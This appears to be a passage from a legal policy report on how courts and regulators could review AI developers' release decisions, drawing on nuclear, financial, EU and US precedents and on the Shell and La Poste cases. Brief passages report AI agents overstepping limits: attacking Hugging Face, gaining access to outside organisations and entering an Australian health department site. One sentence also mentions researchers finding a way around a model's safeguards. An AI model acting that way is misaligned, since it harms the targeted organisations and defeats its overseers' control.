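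Only people whom FINRA punishes or excludes can use this route. An investor who complains about a broker cannot appeal to the SEC if FINRA takes no action.

### Changes at a nuclear plant

A regulator can't approve every change a company makes, and frontier developers update their models constantly. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator of a nuclear plant may change its equipment or procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), unless the change affects the technical specifications in its licence or meets any of eight criteria. These include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident already covered by the plant's safety analysis, and the possibility of a new type of accident. The operator applies the criteria itself. It must send the NRC a summary at least every two years and keep a written evaluation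 of why it did not need approval, and inspectors check a sample of these evaluations.

An AI regulator could adopt much the same rule. A developer could release small updates based on its own written evaluation, but would need approval for any update that might give the model a new kind of dangerous capability.

Southern California Edison relied on the rule when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked after less than a year of use, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of other tubes. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the company should have applied for a licence amendment, which would have entitled the public to ask for a hearing.

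The NRC passed this argument to its staff as a petition under another rule, 10 CFR 2.206, which lets anyone ask the agency to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The staff must give reasons if they refuse, but they need not hold a hearing. The group did better when it challenged one of the NRC's own actions. In May 2013 an NRC licensing board ruled that the staff's review of the company's plan to restart a reactor amounted to a licence amendment, which entitled the group to a hearing. The company closed the plant permanently the next month. The NRC's inspector general later found that inspectors had missed weaknesses in the company's evaluation in 2009.

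Petitions under 2.206 rarely succeed. In 2017 the inspector general reported that none of the 38 petitions filed over four fiscal years had led to an order.

### When the regulator does nothing

On 20 March 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Florida Power & Light v. Lorion* that people whose petitions the NRC rejects must take their challenges directly to the federal appeals courts. On the same day, it ruled in *Heckler v. Chaney* that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, which left most of these challenges with almost no chance of success.

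Larry Chaney and other prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused. The justices held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. They reasoned that the agency can best judge how to use its limited money and staff, and that refusing to act does not coerce anyone. The presumption does not hold if Congress has set guidelines for when the agency must act. The justices left open what would happen if an agency abandoned its statutory duties altogether. Lower courts soon applied *Chaney* to the NRC and declined to review its denials of 2.206 petitions.

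If a regulator modelled on the NRC had read Larkfield's release memo and done nothing, the expert group would probably have had no case, but Larkfield could have sued if the regulator had blocked the release. American courts would therefore hear far more complaints that the regulator was too strict than that it was too lax. A regulator that wanted to avoid litigation would have a reason to approve models.

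Congress can remove *Chaney*'s presumption, as it did for chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act lets anyone petition the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate a chemical. If the agency refuses or does not answer within 90 days, the petitioner can sue, and the judge considers the evidence afresh. Campaigners used this procedure in 2016 to challenge fluoride in drinking water. In 2024 a federal judge in California found that fluoridation posed an unreasonable risk to children's IQ and ordered the EPA to respond, and the agency appealed. A judge can therefore override a regulator's inaction, but this ruling took eight years, and many generations of AI models would be released in that time. English courts have no presumption like *Chaney*'s, though they rarely interfere with a regulator's choice of priorities.

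### KPMG and the private reviewer

Regulators who lack staff often require companies to hire private reviewers. In 2012 Britain's financial regulator found serious failings in how banks had sold small businesses complex products meant to protect against rising interest rates. Barclays and other banks agreed to review their sales and compensate customers. The regulator used a statutory power to require an independent reviewer, and Barclays hired the accountancy firm KPMG. Barclays could not make a customer an offer until KPMG had confirmed that the offer was appropriate, fair and reasonable.

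Holmcroft Properties, a customer unhappy with its offer, sought judicial review of KPMG, arguing that KPMG had approved the offer without giving Holmcroft a fair chance to see and answer the bank's evidence. The High Court rejected the claim in *R (Holmcroft Properties) v KPMG* (2016), and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. The judges accepted that KPMG had a part in the regulator's scheme, but KPMG's powers came from a contract with Barclays, the banks had joined the scheme by agreement, the regulator kept oversight, and Holmcroft could still sue Barclays.

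An evaluator that a developer hires to satisfy a regulator would be in much the same position as KPMG. An English court would probably refuse to review its approval of a model, even if the regulator relied on that approval completely. The public would be worse off than Holmcroft, since people who are merely at risk have nobody to sue. A statute that provides for private evaluators could solve this by making their approvals reviewable, or by requiring the regulator to adopt each approval as its own decision.

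### The EU's AI Office

The European Union comes closest to applying the orthodox model to AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models and gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026).

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's powers as increasing in severity. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

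The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed rules in July. Evaluators may get the same access to a model as the developer's own employees, including its weights, and the Commission can order the company to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings, provide the documents it relied on, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. These steps would give a court a much fuller record than developers now publish.

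Recital 169 of the Act confirms that the EU's courts can review all the Commission's decisions under it. A developer would normally have two months to ask the General Court to annul a decision, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges would apply the "manifest error" test to the Commission's technical assessments. They have more power over fines, which can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 allows the court to cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so it conducts a merits review only of fines.

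The social network X is already using this route to challenge a decision the Commission made in December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X makes eight arguments, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The first is that the Commission never validly notified X of an earlier decision. A developer would probably raise procedural points like this alongside any dispute about safety.

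Outsiders are in a much weaker position, because they can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if they show that it concerns them directly and individually. In 1963 the Court of Justice turned away Plaumann, a German importer of clementines, because any other trader could have imported them too. On that reasoning, nobody has standing to challenge a decision because of a danger that threatens everyone. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of the articles on general-purpose models, so members of the public cannot use it against a model provider. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, and employees can report breaches confidentially. Recognised environmental groups can ask EU institutions to reconsider acts or omissions that break environmental law, then sue over the answer, but AI safety groups have no equivalent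 right.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each headed "Simple request for information". Providers of the riskiest models had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found these insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

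OpenAI and Anthropic may not yet be able to challenge the requests for information in court. In EU competition law, a company can challenge a formal decision demanding information but not a simple request, and the judges might well treat AI the same way. The more important dispute is whether the AI Act applies at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers told reporters that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's powers. The Commission could answer that, under the Act's preamble, providers of the riskiest models are expected to manage those models' risks throughout their life. If it fined either company, the EU's judges would decide which reading was right, and they do not defer to the Commission on questions of law. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open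 that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Washington's measures of June 2026

The United States has no comparable regulator, but its government has controlled some releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models and ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

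According to a Cato Institute commentary, researchers at Amazon found a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic, barring foreign nationals from using the models, apparently including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not enforce that limit reliably, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July after private talks. A later Cato Institute piece objects that the government relied on verbal evidence and published neither its reasons nor a standard for model safety.

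Under State Farm, a court would probably strike down a decision like this. But the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies can still argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution, but they seldom succeed. In 2022 the federal appeal court in Washington rejected such an argument from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour.

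Anthropic would have had a better argument than most, because Congress and the department designed the controls for transfers of goods and fixed information, not for a service that answers questions remotely. It could also have argued that the directive restricted speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California held that export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules.

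The executive order is even harder to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president, and a company that joins a voluntary scheme has no order to contest. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, as Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts. OpenAI could have claimed coercion, since the US Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not suppress speech by threatening companies they regulate. But a developer that will soon need officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue.

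In July the administration let OpenAI release GPT-5.6 widely. The administration published no reasons, and there was no legal standard for judging its decision. If someone who thought the release premature had sued, arguing that the government should have stepped in, *Chaney* would probably have blocked the claim.

### Standards, verifiers and emergency orders

The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato commentators disagree about much in AI policy, but both want Congress to replace this system with one that has clear rules and checks on officials. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

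The fullest plan is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and update the standards regularly, without ever lowering the required margin of safety. Government examiners would check whether each framework met the standards and whether the developer followed it.

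Senior officials could order a developer to stop training, internal use or release if a danger arose that the standards had not anticipated. The order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during a quick court review, but lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The court could uphold it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its Friday letter to Anthropic in court by the following Monday.

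The requirement of "imminent" harm could block orders meant to prevent rare disasters, much as the *Winter* test would. ARI expects its ordinary standards to deal with most such risks. Each framework would have to state when the developer must stop, and work would halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate.

ARI would bring in private verifiers gradually, and only once the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. At first the developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk to work alongside the government's own examiners. Later the government would assign a second verifier and still conduct some examinations itself. The government would always decide whether a framework was good enough, which should also help the plan survive a challenge like the one in *Alpine*.

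*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would give private bodies a larger role. The government would authorise several of them, which would compete to certify developers that opted in. Certified developers would be protected from negligence and similar claims over customers' misuse of their models, whereas ARI's plan gives developers no immunity. If OpenAI had held such a certificate, the families of those killed at Florida State University might have lost their claims. Courts would therefore consider fewer safety decisions than they do now, and because certification would be voluntary, a judge might treat the certificate as a private matter, as in Holmcroft.

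*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a market for private regulatory services and a national register of frontier models. Developers would disclose a model's size, training data, test results and known risks to the government in confidence. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would quickly take a model out of use. A suspension would give a court a clear decision to review, but a failure to suspend would be much harder to contest, particularly because outsiders could not see the disclosures.

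### Capture and missing regulators

The Cato commentators warn that any agency with power over releases will suffer from political interference and from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Judicial review is a reasonable protection against interference, because a company that officials have punished has standing and a motive to sue, and a duty to publish reasons makes a pretext easier to expose. Review is much less useful against capture, because a company that benefits from a lenient regulator will not sue, and *Chaney* or the Plaumann rule will usually bar challenges by anyone else.

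Private verifiers add a conflict of interest. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and congressional investigators criticised the resulting conflicts in 2020. ARI would route verifiers' fees through a government-run fund, limit how much of a verifier's income could come from one developer, rotate verifiers, and restrict staff from moving between verifiers and developers. Developers would still choose one of their two verifiers, so a lenient firm could still attract business. The second verifier is the better safeguard, because a marked disagreement between the two would trigger a government review.

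A more immediate objection is that the regulators barely exist. The EU unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and Christoph reports that even fewer independent experts are qualified to evaluate those models. The research group Pour Demain recommended that the unit have at least 160 staff by 2030, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU was expanding the office. ARI accepts that the United States has no healthy market for verifiers, and asks for dedicated funds and hiring powers so that the government can do the work itself. Ball doubts that even a well-staffed central regulator could adapt fast enough.

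Congress could also create a regulator but leave the public with no remedy when the regulator fails to act. ARI's blueprint would let incident reports and whistleblowers prompt a special examination, but it has no petition procedure for outside experts. Congress could borrow the petition procedure in the Toxic Substances Control Act, shorten its 90-day deadline to a matter of days, and have the court decide only whether the regulator had a coherent reason for refusing a petition.

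## The view that courts should leave safety decisions to developers and legislators

Every proposal so far gives judges some part in safety decisions, by reviewing the developer, hearing a lawsuit against it or reviewing its regulator. Sceptics would give judges little or no part, leaving developers to decide when a model is safe enough and legislators to set limits if the public wants them. Few writers defend the whole of this view. A legal philosopher, free-speech groups and a scholar of court procedure have separately made the arguments for it, and some of them would accept a strong regulator. Sceptics also doubt that judges can follow the technical evidence, and the courts' record with nuclear and chemical regulators is the best way to judge whether they are right.

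### Problems with too many parts

Lon Fuller, a Harvard legal philosopher, argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that some problems do not suit a trial. People take part in a trial by presenting evidence and reasoned argument, and Fuller considered a problem unsuitable if this participation would become meaningless when a court took it on. He called such problems polycentric, or many-centred.

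Fuller's first example was a collection of paintings that a Mrs Timken left to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares", without saying which museum should get which paintings. If the Gallery got the Renoir, it might want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. Lawyers could not sensibly argue about one painting at a time, because every choice affected the others. Fuller compared such problems to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension everywhere, and pulling twice as hard produces a different pattern. If courts set prices, a three-cent rise in the price of aluminium would affect different people from a four-cent rise, so a judge could not be sure who ought to be heard.

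Deciding how and when to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws is a problem of this kind. A full release would help both criminals and the hospital technicians who defend against them. Releasing it only to selected security firms would protect their clients but leave small organisations exposed. A three-month delay would give everyone time to fix flaws, but customers might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. If an expert group sued to stop the release, the court would hear from the group and the developer, but probably not from the hospitals, the small organisations or the competitor.

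Theil (2015), in *Polycentricity*, replies that nearly every legal problem has this character. Tax and contract rulings affect countless people who were never in court, yet nobody proposes barring courts from hearing such cases. Markets and legislatures also overlook people and produce unintended results. Fuller accepted that polycentricity is a matter of degree, and that courts can adjust their rules as new cases expose new problems. His two alternatives to a trial were contract and direction by a manager. For a release decision, the manager would be the developer's chief executive, who can weigh more considerations than a judge can, and do so more quickly. But while a football coach who puts a player in the wrong position loses the match, a developer does not bear most of the losses when criminals use its model against a hospital, so its executives have a reason to neglect those losses.

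Judicial review is also less demanding for a judge than the tasks in Fuller's examples. A judge who could not divide the Timken paintings could still tell whether a trustee had divided them without looking at half the collection. In the security example, the judge would ask whether the developer had considered a restricted release and had a coherent reason for rejecting it.

Fuller's argument is stronger against negligence suits. He imagined a court holding a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. Building underpasses along the whole line might kill more people than it saved, for example through blasting accidents, but the court would hear only from the railway and one injured person. A jury that heard from a single victim of a cyberattack would be in the same position. The argument also applies to injunctions in judicial review, because ordering a developer to withdraw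 a model affects many connected interests at once. This is a good reason to prefer a remand where the danger allows it.

### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Sceptics argue that how much danger the public should accept is a political question, which judges have no mandate to answer. Voters can remove a legislator who answers it badly, but federal judges normally serve for life. Fuller made the related point that an election result stands because a majority chose it, whether or not anyone can defend it rationally, while people expect a court's decision to follow from reasons. Evidence cannot settle where a risk threshold should lie, so a judge who chose one would in effect be casting a vote. Shell has argued in Dutch litigation over its emissions that lawmakers should set such limits.

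Courts have sometimes set numerical targets. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions to 25% below their 1990 level by 2020. That ruling prompted Theil's essay.

A court can review the reasons for a safety decision without setting the level of risk. In the Larkfield example, the court left the company's own threshold in place. A court applying the irrationality ground could in theory reject a threshold as absurdly lax, but the Wednesbury standard is so hard to meet that judges would rarely do so. The sceptics' objection is stronger against a law like SB 1047, under which judges would have had to decide for themselves whether a risk was reasonable.

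They can also point out that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A judge who extended Datafin to developers would impose a duty that elected officials had considered and declined to create. This is a strong objection to judge-made review, but not to review created by statute, because elected legislators would have passed the statute.

Developers have no mandate to make these decisions either. Shareholders elect a company's directors, which helps to justify the business judgment rule, but nobody has elected those directors to choose risks for strangers. Theil adds that the most persuasive advocates of judicial restraint assume that citizens can take part in politics on roughly equal terms. People in other countries cannot vote in California, but AI developed there can affect them, as when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health department site.

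### Whether courts are fast enough

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and a limited first version of GPT-5.6 in June. By 28 September it was deciding whether GPT-6.1 Astra was fit to release. It was therefore making a major release decision at least every four months or so.

Litigation moves much more slowly than AI developers do. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. By May 2026 the case had more than 1,300 docket entries and was still far from resolved in the trial court, according to Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*. If OpenAI made a decision every four months, it could have made seven in that time.

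Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, argues that delay also affects who wins, because companies build businesses that depend on one answer while judges deliberate, which makes it hard for a judge to rule the other way. When he made this argument, the only copyright ruling that had cost an AI company heavily rested on the narrower ground that the copies were pirated. It left training itself lawful and led to a $1.5 billion settlement. A judge asked to withdraw a model that millions of people had come to rely on would face similar pressure.

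But a copyright suit is a poor guide to how long judicial review would take. Much of the New York Times docket consists of disputes about evidence, including records of millions of users' chatbot conversations. A court reviewing a decision works mainly from the decision-maker's existing record, and judges can move quickly when they have to. In 1971 the US government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the case went from the first court filing to a Supreme Court ruling in 15 days. Justice Harlan called the pace "almost irresponsibly feverish" in his dissent.

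A recent AI case shows how quickly courts can realistically rule. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the company asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January, the judge heard argument on 23 February, and he refused the injunction on 4 March, 65 days after the suit began. The appeal has been much slower. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the appeal court heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision ten days later. On this evidence, a first ruling could arrive before a developer's next major release, but a decision on appeal probably could not.

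A legislature could shorten the process by setting deadlines for judges. It could also make duties apply before release, for instance by barring a developer from releasing a model until it has filed its reasons. That duty would apply even if nobody sued. Wilf-Townsend suggests bright-line rules, legal protection for companies that follow them, and competent outside auditors, which would leave less for courts to settle.

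### Whether a model's output is speech

Developers could use the US First Amendment's protection of free speech to challenge an order not to release a model or a duty to explain a release. Its application to models is unresolved. The Garcia case settled before any appeal, and in July 2026 Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had still given no definitive guidance.

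Free-speech advocates are concerned with more than the companies' interests. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without free-speech protection, people could sue to make developers remove views they dislike. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that model output is speech, and that protecting it is better than letting the government decide what a model may tell people. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, relies on the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors.

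In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect speech protection to differ across the parts of a model. Courts would probably treat training algorithms as speech because engineers discuss them with each other. The weights would probably get no protection because they instruct a machine. The output would probably count as the user's speech because the model is the user's tool. On this analysis, a developer would have a weaker speech claim for publishing weights than for running a chatbot, although published weights are harder to recall.

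### Orders not to release

If a model is speech, an order blocking its release is a prior restraint, which American courts almost never allow. In the Pentagon Papers case, two justices whose votes were needed for the majority would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge in Wisconsin found that the government had met this test and barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that AI had yet to demonstrate any destructive power. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided some evidence of such power, but nothing close to what the test requires.

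Courts are more lenient towards licensing schemes. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed officials to require advance approval only if they decided promptly, bore the burden of justifying a refusal, and went to court quickly to defend it. Mark and Scher think that a licensing law for AI could meet these conditions. The First Amendment would then require judicial review of a regulator's decision to block a model, though only for the developer's benefit.

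How courts review a rule also depends on its subject. A rule against releasing models that break into computers is mainly about what a model does, and courts have usually upheld controls on software based on its function. A rule about instructions for making a pathogen restricts speech on a topic, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government can sometimes meet that standard. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack on the United States.

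### Duties to give reasons

A remand avoids most of these difficulties because it asks for a better explanation, but a duty to explain is itself compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
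- The Central Hudson test applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The Zauderer test applies to factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. These need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most of them pass.

In the xAI case, Judge Jesus Bernal applied the Central Hudson test and left the law in force, but said the company had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. xAI wants the appeal court to apply strict scrutiny. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in xAI's favour could endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Although it is a free-speech organisation, the Knight Institute at Columbia University supported California in its *xAI v. Bonta* brief (2026), on the grounds that the public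 needs to know more about these systems.

A duty to explain why a risk is acceptable would be harder to defend in court than a duty to list datasets, because the explanation expresses a judgment. In 2024 the same appeal court blocked a California law that made online services assess the risks they posed to children, reasoning that it forced businesses to give opinions. Those assessments went to the attorney general on request, so a duty to explain might be struck down even if the developer's reasons were kept confidential. But the judges were worried that the state was using companies to censor lawful material, and a report on whether a model can hack a bank raises that concern much less. Courts have also applied the lenient Zauderer test to a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. Legislators could improve a law's chances of surviving a challenge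 by requiring facts, such as what the testers found, what they recommended and what the company did about it.

### Due process and property

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has a protected interest in a model it has not yet built, but they expect companies to argue that money already spent gives them one. They advise legislators to specify when any entitlement begins.

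Due process limits emergency orders by officials more than it limits judicial review, since a developer in court already gets notice, a hearing and a judge. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the company should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to respond. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the export directive of June 2026.

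Trade secrets, which are valuable because competitors do not have them, can be property, as the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A law that makes a company publish a trade secret may therefore amount to taking its property without payment. In xAI's challenge, Judge Bernal accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's claim too general and abstract to succeed, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). In *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Hattingh thinks SB 53 and New York's law are safer from this challenge because they exempt trade secrets and aim to prevent mass casualties. He also suggests that companies could disclose some information only to regulators, which would keep it from competitors.

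### Secret evidence

Sceptics doubt that a court can examine a developer's safety evidence without spreading it. The record behind a release might include valuable training methods, unfixed weaknesses in the safeguards, and detailed accounts of how testers got dangerous help from a model.

Civil courts routinely handle commercial secrets, usually through a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and independent experts see them. In 1985 a federal judge in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formulas on such terms to bottlers who were suing over the price of syrup. The company refused to comply, so a protective order does not guarantee cooperation. If a developer did the same, a reviewing court could easily set aside its decision because there would be no record to support it.

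Security secrets are harder to handle because a leak could endanger people outside the case. Mark and Scher note that American officials often avoid prosecuting leaks because a trial could reveal more secrets. In criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act lets a judge replace classified documents with summaries if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. In the Progressive case, the magazine's lawyers received security clearances but could not share the secret evidence with their clients.

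In Britain's closed hearings, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the excluded party. After seeing the secret evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that party without permission. In 2009 the House of Lords held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough of the case against them to instruct their advocates effectively. In a challenge to an AI developer, the excluded party would often be the expert group, so the court would lose the help of the people best able to criticise the tests. Legislators could reduce that loss by letting a few of the group's experts obtain clearance.

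Many of the questions on review would not require the dangerous details. A judge could tell the group challenging Larkfield about the shortened testing cycle and the testers' warning without describing any hacking tasks.

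## How courts have judged companies' own plans for managing risk

Larkfield is fictional, but Dutch and French judges have reviewed real plans by large companies for managing dangers to the public, from greenhouse gas emissions to accidents among delivery drivers. Their judgments are the closest guide to how a court might treat a safety framework.

### Shell and the unwritten duty of care

In April 2019 Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell in The Hague, where the company then had its headquarters. No statute capped Shell's total emissions, so the group relied on a general article of the Dutch Civil Code, under which anyone who breaks the unwritten rules of proper social conduct commits a civil wrong. A 1965 case shows how judges work out those rules. A delivery man left a cellar hatch open in an Amsterdam café, and a customer fell in. The Dutch Supreme Court weighed how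 likely customers were to miss the hatch, how serious their injuries might be and how easily the delivery man could have prevented the accident. Learned Hand's test for negligence in American law weighs similar factors.

In May 2021 the district court found that Shell was about to breach its duty of care, and called its plans "intangible, undefined and non-binding". Shell had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 and to cut its carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it sells, by 20% by 2030. But a company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise, and Shell had made its ambitions depend on how fast the rest of society moved.

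To decide what that duty required, the judges drew on standards that do not bind companies, including the Paris Agreement, which binds states, and the UN's voluntary principles on business and human rights. Climate scientists had estimated that the world's emissions must fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. The court ordered Shell to cut its group's emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, but let it choose how. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel, about 85% of the total, but Shell only had to make its best efforts to cut those.

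In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order, but it still held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right and that a company like Shell has its own responsibility to cut emissions, even where legislation does not require it. Shell had by then promised to halve emissions from its own operations between 2016 and 2030 and had made good progress, so the judges saw no threat of a breach on those emissions.

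The judges could not find a percentage cut in customers' emissions that applied to Shell in particular. The global figure of 45% is an average across every country and industry. Studies of the oil and gas sector gave widely different figures, and even a sector average might not suit a single company. For instance, if a supplier sells gas to a customer who used to burn coal, the supplier's reported emissions rise even though global emissions fall. The judges also doubted that an order would achieve much, because Shell resells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, and a competitor could sell the same fuel if Shell stopped.

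Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that a duty without a target requires too little of Shell, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Shell says a binding target would be ineffective and counter-productive, according to AFP's report from the hearing on 22 May 2026, *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). The Supreme Court hears no new evidence. It checks whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their findings adequately, which is close to judicial review. The Advocate General, an independent adviser, gives an opinion before the court rules. Insurance Journal expected the opinion later in 2026 and the ruling early in 2027. The case was still pending on 13 October, according to *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026), and there was no public sign of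 the opinion by early December.

Milieudefensie began a second case against Shell in 2026 to stop it from developing new oil and gas fields. The appeal judges in the first case had remarked that such investments might conflict with Shell's duty. *Background of the Shell litigation*, by the Dutch law firm Loyens & Loeff, places the new case in a wider trend in which claimants ask for specific preventive conduct instead of an abstract outcome. A judge can forbid a particular project without calculating a percentage, so the new claim may avoid the problem that defeated the first.

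In May 2026, by contrast, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz by campaigners who wanted the companies to stop selling combustion-engine cars. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) describes the rulings as the first final judgments by a European country's top civil court on whether private law obliges companies to cut emissions. The Dutch Supreme Court could still reach the same conclusion.

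### What a French vigilance plan must contain

French judges have more to work with, because a statute tells them what a company's plan must include. Parliament passed the duty of vigilance law in 2017. Its supporters often cited the 2013 collapse of Rana Plaza in Bangladesh, which killed more than a thousand people in a building where workshops made clothes for international brands. The law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. As the Paris Court of Justice (2026) explains, a plan must contain:

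- a risk map that identifies, analyses and ranks risks of serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment;
- procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
- suitable measures to reduce the risks or prevent serious harm;
- an alert system, which the company must set up in consultation with its trade unions;
- a way of monitoring whether the measures work.

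The company must publish the plan and carry it out. Anyone with a sufficient interest can formally notify the company of a fault. If the company has not fixed it after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance, with a daily penalty if necessary. They do not have to show that the fault has harmed anyone.

Parliament had also wanted fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them out because terms such as "reasonable vigilance measures" were too vague to justify a penalty. A court can therefore order a company to fix a bad plan but cannot fine the company for writing it.

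### A postal service's risk map

La Poste, the French postal group, was the first company to lose a full judgment under the law. A union, SUD PTT, complained that its plan was inadequate, and in December 2023 a Paris court ordered the company to fix every part of the plan except the measures for reducing risk. The judges refused to order the specific measures the union wanted against undeclared work, harassment and psychological strain, and they set no daily penalty. The Cour d'appel de Paris upheld the order on appeal in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025).

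La Poste had listed its risks in general terms without ranking them by severity. It had also described many of them as "controlled" or minor, so its assessment already allowed for the effect of its precautions. The appeal judges held that a company must identify its worst risks separately from its efforts to reduce them. They also noted that La Poste had its subcontractors' drivers checked for valid licences and alcohol, although its risk map mentioned nothing more specific than accidents at work. The map omitted illegal work, despite evidence that it was a prominent risk.

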